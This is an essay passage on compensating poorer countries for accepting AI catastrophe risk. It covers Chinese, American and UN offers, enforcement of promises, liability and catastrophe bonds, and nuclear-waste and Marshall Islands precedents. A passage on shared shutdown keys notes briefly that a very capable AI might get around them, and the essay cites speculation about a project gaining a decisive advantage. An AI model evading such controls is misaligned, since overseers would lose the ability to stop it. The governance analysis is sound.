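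This package is small as compensation. If 130 countries shared the training places equally, each would get about 38. Even at a generous $20,000 a place, the courses would cost $100 million, less than two cents per person outside the United States and China. The weather system might well be worth more, since early warnings of floods and storms save lives. It is also a narrow system that would be hard to turn into a weapon.

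Xi attached no conditions and did not ask anyone to keep quiet about risk. In the speech, he called for keeping AI under human control and for measures against losing that control. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase that probably refers to American limits on technology exports. China might therefore hope for political support in return. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, describes the package as part of a bid for more influence over how the world governs AI, and SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

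Members get seats in WAICO's decision-making Council, but none of the organisation's three priorities gives Kenya a say over what a Chinese company trains next. Those priorities are building skills, matching countries that need technology with those that supply it, and supporting the United Nations.

The United States mainly offers to sell AI technology. President Donald Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, set up an export programme in which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell them to. The government can support these exports with loans, guarantees and other finance. The order committed no fixed sum to buyers, and every package must comply with American export controls and rules about who may use the technology.

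Only the subsidy in such a deal could count as compensation. If an American agency lent a country $1 billion for a data centre at 4% interest when the market rate was 6%, the country would save about $20 million in the first year. The rest of the deal would be an ordinary purchase, which the country might still want to make.

The order's stated aim is to keep American technology dominant and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. It does not require buyers to stay silent about catastrophe risk. But Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A government negotiating for American chips may therefore hesitate to propose international controls on AI, even if nobody has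 asked it not to.

United Nations members agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to look for voluntary ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. Secretary-General António Guterres has since called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. The fund was still a proposal when the General Assembly met in September 2026. Spent evenly, $3 billion would provide 47 cents for each person outside the United States and China. In the country that consumes $2,000 a head, a single payment of 47 cents would compensate someone for a risk of between about 1 in 770,000 and 1 in 510,000.

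| Offer | What it provides | Money committed | Conditions | Silence about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's pledges and WAICO | Training, regional centres, weather warnings and seats in WAICO | No sum stated | None stated; WAICO is open to any state | Not asked for; political support perhaps expected |
| American export programme | Packages of AI technology, mainly for sale | No fixed sum; loans and guarantees available | American export controls and limits on users | Not asked for; perhaps implied by opposition to global rules |
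| UN fund (proposal) | Skills, data and computing power | Target of $3 billion | Voluntary contributions; terms for recipients unsettled | Absent |

The UN fund is the least likely of the three to buy countries' silence about AI risk, since Guterres has also called for a global framework for managing that risk, with independent oversight. It also gives countries the weakest claim on the developer states, because those states would not have to contribute.

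### What other governments asked for in September 2026

Governments had an unusually good opportunity at the General Assembly to say what they would want in return for accepting AI catastrophe risk. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from only five statements four years earlier. The Security Council also held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a possible loss of human control.

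Many of the governments quoted in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) wanted technology. Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed the proposed UN fund. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Others mainly wanted influence. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every state should have had the chance to shape the rules for a technology that will affect them all, and Türkiye's president called for a UN convention.

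South Korea proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which everyone would have access to the basic benefits of AI in areas such as healthcare, social security and housing. It did not present this as payment for accepting AI risk. It is also offering to provide some of the help itself, through a hub that would bring together the AI centres of six development banks, including the World Bank. The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026) reports that the minister, Lee Hyoung-il, linked the plan to South Korea's own history of receiving aid. Neither the proposal nor his speech included a budget.

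A different group of countries asked for safety measures. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and work towards a possible international institution. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) counted 21 countries behind the appeal, while the Norwegian government counted 22 leaders. The United States and China did not join. The appeal sought limits on how developers release frontier models, and the main demands that Jahangir and Hendrix list do not mention payment.

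Pakistan asked for both access and safety. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The term "pacing" had become common in July, when more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Arms Control Association, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Dar feared that a few countries would set the pace and use restrictions to hold everyone else back. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the risks of uncontrolled AI "would be borne by all", so managing them could not be left to a handful of companies or governments.

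That is very close to the external-cost argument, but Dar drew a different conclusion from it. He asked for a share in the decisions and did not offer to accept the risk in return for technology. If the speech offered a bargain, it was the opposite one, that Pakistan might support slower development as long as it did not lose access to the technology.

Nigeria came closer to accepting the risk without protest, apparently without asking for compensation. Its vice president, Kashim Shettima, said the country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating AI in advance. A government that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to demand much for accepting the risk, and may worry more about missing out on the gains. If that belief is wrong, any compensation based on it would be too low.

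Countries therefore seem to treat access, influence and safety as separate demands in these speeches, and some make more than one of them. None of the speakers quoted offered to drop a safety demand in exchange for technology. This is only moderate evidence that no government would make that trade, because one that had privately agreed to keep quiet would be unlikely to announce it at the United Nations. But membership of WAICO has not obviously silenced anyone. Pakistan praised the organisation in the same speech in which it warned about uncontrolled AI. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, another founding member, accused technology companies of promoting a race without ethical limits. Neither country singled out China, WAICO's host, so the speeches don't show how freely a member would criticise it.

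Two governments mentioned minerals that could give them bargaining power. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mentioned its cobalt when it spoke about AI infrastructure. South Africa linked its call for an African role in making the rules to the continent's critical minerals, and wanted more of the processing and technological development to happen in Africa. Neither country threatened to withhold minerals over catastrophe risk.

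### Whether markets would spread AI anyway

A serious objection to paying in technology is that companies would sell much of it everywhere anyway, so a deal would often just provide it sooner. Suppose the service worth $60 a year would have reached everyone twelve months later without a deal. Early access is then worth $60 once, about 2% of the $2,400 to $3,600 that each person would need for a 1% risk. A developer could make the deal look much better by valuing the service at its list price. A $20 monthly subscription would count as $240 a year, but someone who lives on $2,000 a year would not have paid that much for it. A fair valuation would use the extra income or health the service brings.

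The objection is weaker where people can't use what the market supplies. Hundreds of millions of people, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, have no electricity at home. Others lack a reliable connection, a model that works well in their language, or the training to use one. If only half the population could use the $60 service, it would be worth an average of $30 per person, even if the developer gave everyone an account. Power supply came up in South Korea's plans too. The Korea Herald reports that Lee Hyoung-il and the president of the World Bank discussed using South Korean nuclear technology to provide developing countries with stable electricity.

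Countries can't always buy the technology they want, because developers withhold some of their strongest models and governments restrict exports of the best chips. Early access to a withheld model could therefore be a valuable payment. But if the developer is withholding the model because it is dangerous, sharing it widely could add to the risk. Electricity, technical training and medical tools avoid that problem. They also reach poor countries slowly without help, and a developer would find it hard to take most of them back.

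## Making promises of payment hold

Most of the payments described so far would arrive only after the recipient had done its part. A non-developer state would stop objecting now, the developer would build stronger systems over the following years, and the money or technology would come out of the gains. By then the developer might need nothing more from the country it had promised to pay. A government that foresees this has little reason to trust the promise, even if an enforceable deal would leave both sides better off.

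Promises of payment face a commitment problem, because a country cannot convince others that it will keep a promise it will later gain by breaking. The Coase theorem assumes a binding contract, but no court can make the United States or China pay.

### Why the stronger side cannot bind itself

A commitment problem can cause a war. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) describes two states that know each other's strength exactly and would both prefer peace, but may still fight because one is getting stronger. Suppose, for example, that the two states divide something worth 100 a year in proportion to their chances of winning a war. Each has a 50% chance today, but from next year the rising state would have a 90% chance.

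The declining state can fight now, for an expected 50 a year, or wait and get at most 10 a year from next year on. If it values each year's gains at 95% of the previous year's, fighting is worth 1,000 minus the cost of the war. Waiting is worth at most 290, even if the rising state gives it the whole 100 this year. The declining state will therefore fight unless the war would cost it more than 710. The rising state would gladly promise to keep sharing equally, but both sides know it will ask for more once it can.

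The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to a state that is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack. Kenya and Peru can't realistically go to war, so they can only decide whether to use what little leverage they have while it is still effective.

States often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon points out that this doesn't work when breaking a promise could eliminate the other side, because the victim could not then retaliate. Concessions can also weaken the country that makes them. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands, partly because its leaders expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Taiwan would run a similar risk if it agreed to let its chip industry move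 to the United States in return for yearly payments, since it would be giving up the reason anyone would pay it.

Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, found the same problem inside countries. Nobody can enforce a contract against the state, because the state is the one that enforces contracts. A ruler who promises low taxes can take everything once the citizens have invested. The ruler could instead give up power in exchange for a pension, but would then have no way to make the citizens pay it. Likewise, a developer state that keeps its AI lead cannot credibly promise not to exploit it, and one that hands its lead to an international body cannot make that body honour its side of the bargain. *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the basic theory with a laboratory experiment, in which players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if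 someone had to give up power to use them.

### When a promise enforces itself

A promise can hold without a court if breaking it costs more than keeping it. Suppose a developer has agreed to pay T every year, and outsiders will stop cooperating for good if it ever fails to pay. The developer keeps paying as long as

T ≤ b·d/(1−d)

Here b is what the developer gains from the agreement each year after making the payment, and d is its discount factor, the value today of a gain of 1 next year. A developer that breaks its promise saves T once but loses b in every later year, and those losses are worth b·d/(1−d) today.

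With d = 0.95, the future is worth 19 times the yearly gain. If b is 1, the developer will keep a promise to pay up to 19 a year. At that limit, the outsiders' cooperation is worth 20 a year to the developer, because b is what remains after the payment. A developer with this discount factor will therefore keep a promise to pay up to 95% of what the cooperation is worth to it.

A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead so large that its holder could override all other states. A developer with such a lead could make its own chips and do without foreign customers, so the outsiders' cooperation would be worth very little to it. If b falls to 0.01, the largest self-enforcing payment falls to 0.19. A developer that would once have kept a promise to pay 19 a year would then break a promise to pay 1.

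A smaller change could also end the payments. In the earlier bargaining example, outsiders who could make the developer lose 10 received a payment of 4. If those were yearly amounts, the developer would stop paying once its loss from obstruction fell below about 4.2 a year.

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes, as speculation, how a decisive advantage might arise. The first project to build artificial general intelligence could quickly develop much stronger systems, automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm its rivals without bloodshed. This would be more likely if AI improved very fast and one project pulled far ahead. If the United States and China stayed close in AI capability, each would still want other countries' markets, materials and support, so promises to those countries would be easier to believe. Their rivalry could therefore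 make compensation more reliable, even though it also makes a catastrophe more likely.

Even the possibility of a decisive advantage weakens a promise today. Acemoglu shows that a ruler who may lose power cares less about future cooperation, which makes an unenforced agreement harder to sustain. The same adjustment works for any event that could end the developer's interest in paying, and it multiplies d by the chance that the event does not happen in a given year.

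| Event that would end the interest in paying | Chance each year | Largest yearly payment when b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19 |
| Human extinction | 1% | 15.8 |
| The developer gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 5.9 |
| A leader who cares only about gains in office loses power | 25% | 2.5 |

If everyone knew what year the advantage would arrive, the promise might collapse at once. The developer would not pay in the last year before the advantage arrived, because it would have no later cooperation to protect. Outsiders who expected this would stop cooperating that year, which would remove the reason to pay the year before, and so on back to the present.

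These calculations include only self-interest, and a developer with a decisive advantage might choose to pay anyway. It would probably be so rich that keeping its promise would cost it little. Bostrom suggests that foreign aid of a fraction of one percent of GDP could then fund a very large handout to everyone in the world. If the American economy grew tenfold, to about $300 trillion, 0.3% of it would be $900 billion a year. That would be enough to give everyone alive the $60 to $90 a year that someone who consumes $2,000 a year would need to accept a 1% risk. Bostrom also warns that states and donors might behave differently after such a change. The developer may well be generous, but a country that relies on generosity has no way to enforce payment.

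### A later government may withdraw its consent

The developer also has reason to doubt that the deal will last. A government that accepts money in 2027 may lose the next election to a party that opposed the deal, and even the government that signed might change its mind after a serious AI accident. If a country has a 10% chance of withdrawing its consent each year, that consent will last ten years on average. A developer that paid in advance for 40 years would usually get much less than it paid for.

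A non-developer state should be very reluctant to give consent that no later government can withdraw, though that is the obvious thing to ask for. The developer has a reason to keep paying because the state could resume its opposition. If the state gives up that power, b is zero, and so is the largest self-enforcing payment.

Rent is a more sensible model. A tenant pays at the start of each month for that month, so neither side has to trust the other very far. A developer could likewise pay at the start of each year for a country's acceptance of the risk that year. But a year of frontier AI development can create a danger that lasts much longer, so each payment would have to cover all the risk added that year.

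### When the harm exceeds what the payer owns

A promise to compensate people after human extinction is worthless, because there would be no payer, recipient or court. It also gives the developer no additional reason to be careful, since its owners would be dead whether or not it owed compensation.

Smaller catastrophes raise a similar problem because the company responsible may not have enough money to pay for the damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make them liable for $100,000 as if it would cost only $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage, because the company could never lose more than it owns.

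Even the largest AI companies could be judgment-proof. Suppose an AI system causes an epidemic that kills 10 million people in countries where consumption is $2,000 per person. At $360,000 per life, the estimate used earlier, the loss is $3.6 trillion. A company worth $1.75 trillion could pay less than half of that, and in practice much less, because its share price would collapse.

Now suppose safety work that costs $10 billion would cut the chance of the epidemic from 1% to 0.5%. The work would prevent $18 billion in expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if the company must pay for any harm it causes, up to everything it owns, the work reduces its expected payout by only $8.75 billion, so the company would save money by skipping it.

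The result changes under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it failed to take proper care. If proper care includes the safety work, a company that does the work owes nothing even if the epidemic happens. Doing the work then saves the company 1% of $1.75 trillion, or $17.5 billion, so the company does it. Shavell found that negligence rules are generally better than strict liability at getting companies to take care, but the families of the dead would receive nothing from a careful company. A court or regulator would also have to know what proper care for frontier AI involves.

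Insurance only partly solves the problem. If the person with $30,000 buys cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would not have had to cover without insurance, so they may prefer to go without. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require companies to hold a minimum amount of money. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warned that such rules may shut out companies with few assets, and that insurance weakens the incentive to be careful when the insurer can't see how careful the company is. An AI insurer would face this second problem unless it could inspect the developer's systems and working practices.

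Developer states are richer than any company, but they are hard to collect from because foreign courts can rarely seize a government's property, and a government can usually change its own laws to avoid a debt.

### What compensation funds and catastrophe bonds could cover

An international fund could at least ensure that some money exists before a disaster. Tran examines the European rules for nuclear accidents as a possible model for AI. Under the Paris Convention, the plant operator is liable without proof of fault. Private insurance provides at least €700 million, the operator's country at least €500 million and the member states together at least €300 million. Victims bring their claims against one party in one country.

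The €1.5 billion total would matter a lot after a local accident, but after an epidemic that killed 10 million people, it would come to €150 for each death. An AI fund would also need rules on who pays into it. Tran notes that countries with little or no nuclear industry have questioned why they should share the cost of accidents elsewhere, and non-developer states could make the same complaint. If governments covered most of the losses, AI companies would keep their profits while taxpayers bore the risk. It would be hard to decide which company was responsible when one had trained a model and several others had adapted it.

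The vaccine injury schemes run by international organisations during the Covid-19 pandemic may suit poorer countries better. They paid people, including those in war zones and countries with weak courts, without requiring a finding of fault. A similar AI scheme could help someone injured when a hospital system failed, though the scheme's managers would still have to show that AI caused the injury.

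AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers raise the money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a high yearly return, estimated at 10% to 14%. If a disaster fits the definition in the contract, the entity pays out the money and the investors lose it.

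AI Frontiers calculates that five large developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, and that the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would provide only $500 for each death in the epidemic. The bonds put the money outside the developer's control from the beginning, so victims don't depend on the developer's ability or willingness to pay. But the contract must name victims as beneficiaries, or the payout might only protect the developer's finances.

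Whether and when victims are paid also depends on how the contract defines a disaster. A contract that pays only after a court ruling may leave them waiting for years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is faster but may not cover disasters that nobody thought to list.

AI Frontiers proposes charging developers more if they have poor safety ratings, and predicts that this would also make extinction less likely. That is plausible if the same precautions prevent large and small disasters, but the price of the bonds would not reflect the risk of extinction. Investors would not demand a higher return for covering extinction, because they would not be alive to miss the money. The incentive would also be weak at first, because an extra $10 million a year is trivial to a company worth $1.75 trillion.

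### Which safeguards survive a decisive advantage

A country negotiating for payment can ask for several kinds of security. Most deter default by penalizing it, so they stop working if the developer no longer fears anything other states could do.

| Safeguard | While other states still have leverage | After a decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Protects the recipient fully | Protects whatever people have already used |
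| Escrow | Works if the account is out of the developer's reach | Fails for money still in the account |
| Shares held abroad | Give investors a reason to oppose default | Fail |
| Data centres on foreign soil | Give the host something to seize | Mostly fail |
| Shared shutdown keys | Let a group of countries stop the systems | Probably fail |
| Treaty | Makes default embarrassing and possibly illegal | Fails |
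| Payment in stages | Limits how much the developer owes at any time | Protects past stages only |

Payment in advance is reliable because it doesn't depend on any later decision by the developer. A developer that could override every other state could still freeze a bank account, but it could not take back money that had already bought someone ten years of better health. The risk of extinction is another reason to spend the money early. Someone who receives $2,400 and spreads it evenly over 40 years will have used only $600 if everyone dies after ten. The drawbacks are that developers cannot afford large advance payments and that a recipient might take the money and object anyway.

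Escrow means that an independent third party holds money and releases it under agreed conditions. If the developer loses a deposit K when it defaults, the earlier condition becomes

T ≤ K + b·d/(1−d)

With b at only 0.01, a deposit of 0.81 would be enough to secure a payment of 1 a year. So escrow could make up for a large loss of leverage, as long as the custodian could refuse to return the money. A bank in Switzerland or Singapore might resist ordinary diplomatic pressure, but it could not resist a state with a decisive strategic advantage, and K would then be zero too.

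Shares held abroad offer less security than they seem to, because the law of the company's home country largely decides what rights they give. Bostrom suggests holding some intellectual property through companies overseas, as oil and mining firms do to protect themselves from unstable governments. He also relies on influential shareholders to oppose a seizure, but shareholders at home could gain if their government cancelled only the foreigners' shares. If foreigners held 30% of a company, cancelling their shares would increase everyone else's stake by 43%. Shareholders at home might still object for fear of a wider attack on property, at least while their government needed foreign investors.

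Bostrom also proposes placing data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. This could deter an ordinary default, since a developer would not want to lose billions of dollars' worth of chips. However, the developer might be able to delete its models remotely before the host took over, and the chips would lose value as newer ones came out. If the developer failed to delete the models, the host would gain a copy of a potentially dangerous system. The arrangement would also protect the host more than anyone else. For example, Chad would gain nothing from a data centre in the United Arab Emirates unless the Emirati government was willing to seize it on Chad's behalf.

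Shared shutdown keys would give outsiders more direct power. In Bostrom's version, several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the developer's data centres, which keep running only if enough messages arrive. Suppose nine countries hold keys and the data centres need four messages. Any six countries, but no fewer, could then shut them down by withholding their messages. Poor countries would need keys of their own, or a treaty that obliged the key holders to act for them.

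The keys would be useful only if the developer could not remove them or run its systems somewhere else. Inspectors would have to check the hardware and look for undeclared data centres. A very capable AI might still find a way around the keys, so key holders should not count on using them after a developer has gained a decisive advantage. They would have to use them earlier, by refusing to let a major training run start until the payment had arrived. The same countries could then also refuse for safety reasons.

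A treaty alone adds less. It can set out what each side owes, and a developer that broke it would find it harder to make other agreements. But governments withdraw from treaties, and the US Congress can override one with a later law. Forethought recommends giving countries outside the leading project major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty, but it doesn't explain what would make those assurances credible once the project has a decisive advantage.

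Paying in stages reduces how much each side has to trust the other. The developer might pay a tenth of the total before each of ten major training runs. But an early run could produce the decisive advantage, and the developer would then have no reason to make the remaining payments. If each of the ten runs is equally likely to be the decisive one, a country promised 100 in total will receive 55 on average. To receive 100 on average, it would have to ask for about 18 before each run instead of 10. The country would be safer still if it asked for larger payments at the beginning and combined the stages with shutdown keys, so that the developer could not simply skip a payment.

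### How rich countries kept their $100 billion climate promise

Climate finance shows how governments treat a large promise that nobody can enforce. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide developing countries with $100 billion a year by 2020 to deal with climate change. That was roughly 0.2% of the rich countries' combined output, and they faced no set penalty for missing the target.

Rich countries first met their climate aid target in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion (Weise, 2026, *Rich countries meet climate aid goal*). The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024. This is some evidence that reputation and goodwill can get countries to pay without a court to enforce the promise. But a two-year delay, which is only an annoyance in a climate programme, could be fatal to an AI agreement if the developer gained a decisive advantage in the meantime.

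The figures come from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries and include many of those that made the promise. The OECD counts money that developed countries "provided and mobilised", which includes private investment that public money helped to attract. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026), public finance made up $101.6 billion of the 2024 total and private finance $30.5 billion. Export credits account for most of the small remainder. Counting only public money, rich countries would have beaten the target in 2024 by less than 2%.

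Borrowers must repay much of that public money. *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, by Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups, objects that loans still dominate public climate finance and add to poor countries' debts. A $100 million loan counts as $100 million, even if the borrower's only real gain is a lower interest rate. Climate Action Network International's *OECD Climate Finance report* (2026) quotes the group's director as saying that rich countries had only "technically" exceeded the goal, and points to steep cuts in development aid since 2024. Hijauku's *New OECD figures show climate finance reaching $136.7bn in 2024* reports a concern that governments are relabelling money from their shrinking aid budgets as climate finance.

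The poorest countries received little of the money. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) puts their share at $9.6 billion in 2024, down from a peak of $11.1 billion in 2022. The 2024 amount was 7% of the total, or roughly $14 per person in those countries, and some of it was loans.

Recipients also have to wait a long time to find out whether rich countries have paid. The promise ran until 2025, but the OECD does not expect to have figures for that year before 2027. Governments have since set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, and the first official progress report is due in 2028. A country that accepted AI risk one year at a time, in return for payment, could not wait two years to learn whether to withdraw its acceptance. An AI agreement would need an auditor that recipients helped choose, accounts within months, and a rule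 that only grants and the subsidised part of loans count as payment.

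## Learning from past payments for bearing a danger

Nobody has yet paid a country to accept AI catastrophe risk, but governments have offered people money to live with other dangers. When researchers asked Swiss villagers whether they would host nuclear waste in return for payment, support was half what it had been without payment. In South Korea, towns competed for a waste site that came with a large grant, and nearly 90% of voters in the winning town approved it. The United States paid the Marshall Islands for damage from nuclear tests, and the islands' government later tried and failed to reopen the settlement.

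### Why an offer of money halved support in Switzerland

In 1993 Switzerland needed somewhere to bury low- and medium-level radioactive waste, and the leading candidate was Wolfenschiessen, a mountain village. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents. They first asked whether residents would accept the waste if parliament chose their community. They then asked again, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, ranging from $2,175 to $6,525.

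Acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% when residents were offered money, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post on the economists' 1997 paper. So at least 80 of the 305 people agreed to take the waste for nothing and then refused to take it for money. In a second survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the offer made no difference, and when the interviewers raised it, to as much as $8,700 a year, only one person who had refused changed their mind.

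Frey argues that the money displaced a sense of duty. Suppose a villager's fear of the waste has a weight of 60 and their sense of duty a weight of 70, so they accept. An offer worth 20 makes them treat the decision as a sale, and duty no longer counts. They now compare 20 with 60 and refuse, and would accept only an offer above 60. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, expect this to happen when people feel that a payment is an attempt to control them. If they see it as support, it can strengthen their own motives instead.

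On this theory a large enough offer should work, but the Swiss surveys never offered that much. Some people may also have taken the offer as a sign of danger. Few respondents linked the size of the payment to the size of the risk, which counts against that explanation, though an offer of any size might have worried them.

Psychologists have argued over how common the effect is. Two reviews of laboratory experiments in the 1990s concluded that it was largely a myth. Frey and Jegen rely on a later review of 97 measured effects, which included studies that the earlier two had left out and separated interesting tasks from dull ones. It found that rewards reliably weakened people's own interest in the interesting tasks, but not in the dull ones, where they had no interest to lose.

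A more practical reason for doubt is that people may vote differently from how they answer surveys. In 1994 the residents of Wolfenschiessen approved the repository after its developer offered the village compensation. Voters in the surrounding canton blocked it in 1995 and again in 2002. So the surveys are good evidence that an offer of money can put people off, but weak evidence that a negotiated package will fail.

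The effect may also be smaller for AI. Swiss villagers had used the electricity whose generation produced the waste, and somebody in Switzerland had to take it. Kenyans owe no similar duty to an American or Chinese company, so an offer of money would displace little sense of duty, much as with the dull tasks in the laboratory. Kenyans who object on principle might still see the money as a bribe, and a government that accepted it could lose support at home.

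Distrust would probably matter more. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans about a planned site at Yucca Mountain. Their willingness to accept it depended especially on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and how much they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. A payment changes neither. A developer state would do better to agree on inspections and safety limits before it mentions a price, and to test any offer on a sample of the public before announcing it.

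### How Gyeongju came to vote for a waste site

South Korea began looking for a nuclear waste site in 1986 and failed for almost twenty years. Officials usually chose a place, announced it and then tried to defend the choice against local opposition. People trusted their scientific assurances less after 1995, when the science ministry called Gulup Island one of the safest places and an active fault then turned up in the area.

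Money alone did not solve the problem. According to Choi's *Innovations in Managing Intractable Public Conflicts*, the government offered about 213 billion won in 2000. Seven local governments applied, but all withdrew because of political trouble at home. In 2003 the government offered about 300 billion won, and the governor of Buan County applied without a residents' vote. Protesters fought riot police there for almost a year before the government gave up.

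In 2005 the same sum drew four towns into a contest. The government had changed nearly everything else about the offer.

| | Buan, 2003 | Gyeongju, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Special grant | About 300 billion won | About 300 billion won |
| Who had to agree to the application | The county governor | The mayor and the local council |
| Residents' vote | None | Compulsory |
| Legal backing for the package | Weaker | A special law |
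| Hazard | Low- and intermediate-level waste, plus temporary storage of spent fuel | Low- and intermediate-level waste only |

South Korea's *Special Act on Assistance to the Locations of Facilities for Disposal* (2005) promised the host town a grant, a share of the fees for each delivery of radioactive waste, and the head office of the company that runs the country's nuclear plants, but left the size of the grant to a presidential decree. It also banned facilities for spent nuclear fuel, which is far more radioactive, from the host area. The ban and the requirement for a vote took effect in March 2005, seven months before anyone voted, so residents did not have to rely on a promise to enact them later.

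The town with the highest approval would get the site, provided at least a third of its eligible voters took part and more than half of those voted yes. South Korea's National Election Commission, which ran the vote on 2 November, published the turnout and approval rates below. The last column is turnout multiplied by approval.

| Town | Turnout | In favour, among those who voted | In favour, among all eligible voters |
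|---|---|---|---|
| Gyeongju | 70.8% | 89.5% | 63% |
| Gunsan | 70.2% | 84.4% | 59% |
| Yeongdeok | 80.2% | 79.3% | 64% |
| Pohang | 47.7% | 67.5% | 32% |

The grant was worth $288 million at the time, according to Atomic Insights' *Gyeongju, South Korea wins competitive referendum for waste storage facility*. That is a one-time payment of about $1,400 per eligible voter in Gyeongju, whereas the Swiss survey offered at least $2,175 a year. The Korean money went to the city for public projects, which may have made it feel less like a bribe. Choi writes that the government also promised 6.2 trillion won for local economic development, about twenty times the grant, and had offered the same in 2003.

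Choi credits the new procedure for the success. Huh (2013), in *Justice, Democracy and the Siting of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, agrees that letting residents decide mattered more than safety or compensation. The failure in Buan shows that 300 billion won was not enough by itself. But the government introduced the vote and dropped spent fuel from the proposal at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Buan's residents might also have accepted low-level waste alone, such as used gloves and clothing, if somebody had asked them.

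The vote was also less free than the approval rate suggests. Nuke Info Tokyo's *South Korean nuclear waste dump vote*, an account by an anti-nuclear campaigner who visited during the campaign, alleges that officials applied for absentee ballots on other people's behalf, accompanied elderly people to the polling booth and told them to vote yes. It also mentions reports of vote buying. The campaigner was not neutral, but Huh, who worked in Korean local government, also judged the process too flawed to be democratic. Huh questioned how voluntary the choice had been, given Gyeongju's stagnant economy. A later Korean study, *Reconstructing the Gyeongju Low to Intermediate Radioactive Waste Disposal Site Selection*, found that residents had come to see the referendum as undemocratic.

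Competition between towns pushed approval up. A resident who voted no risked losing the grant to a rival town, and local politicians had good reason to campaign for the highest possible yes vote. A developer state could put the same pressure on poor countries by offering a payment only to the first twenty that signed. Their signatures would then be weak evidence that the payment was enough.

In September 2025, a committee of Gyeongju's city council complained that the government had promised 8.5 billion won a year in support fees and paid only 1.6 billion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gyeongju City Council Issues Statement from National Project Promotion and Nuclear Power*. The fees fell short because they depend on how much waste arrives, and deliveries were late. The council has an interest in making the shortfall look bad, but the contract does have a weakness, because the town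 accepted the site all at once while part of its income depended on how fast others filled it. A country paid with a share of AI profits would face the same problem, because the profits could arrive later than the danger.

The council also wants payment for other nuclear material in the city, including spent fuel in dry storage at its power plant. The 2005 ban did not provide another place to put that fuel. A law passed in February 2025 plans for a permanent disposal site only by 2060, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korea enacts legislation on high-level waste* (2025). At the council's protest, one resident threatened to block deliveries of waste if the government kept ignoring the city. Gyeongju has unusually strong leverage for a small town because the waste has to travel along its roads.

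### What the Marshall Islands signed away

The Marshall Islands case is the closest precedent for a powerful state settling with a small one over a danger it had imposed. Between 1946 and 1958, the United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons at the atolls of Bikini and Enewetak. It was then governing the islands for the United Nations, so the islanders had no independent government that could refuse. In 1954, a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo spread dangerous fallout over the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utrik.

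About 5,000 Marshall Islanders sued in the United States in the early 1980s for more than $5 billion, and the court let several of their claims go forward. Meanwhile, the United States and the Marshall Islands negotiated a settlement as part of the Compact of Free Association, which has governed their economic and strategic relations since 1986. Under the *Agreement Between the Government of the United States and the Government of the Marshall Islands*, signed in 1983, the United States paid $150 million into a fund.

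In return, the Marshall Islands gave up all claims over the tests, "past, present and future", on behalf of itself and its citizens. American courts had to dismiss the pending cases and could not hear new ones. The Marshall Islands also agreed to cover the cost if any of its citizens won such a claim in court, up to $150 million, which was the whole payment.

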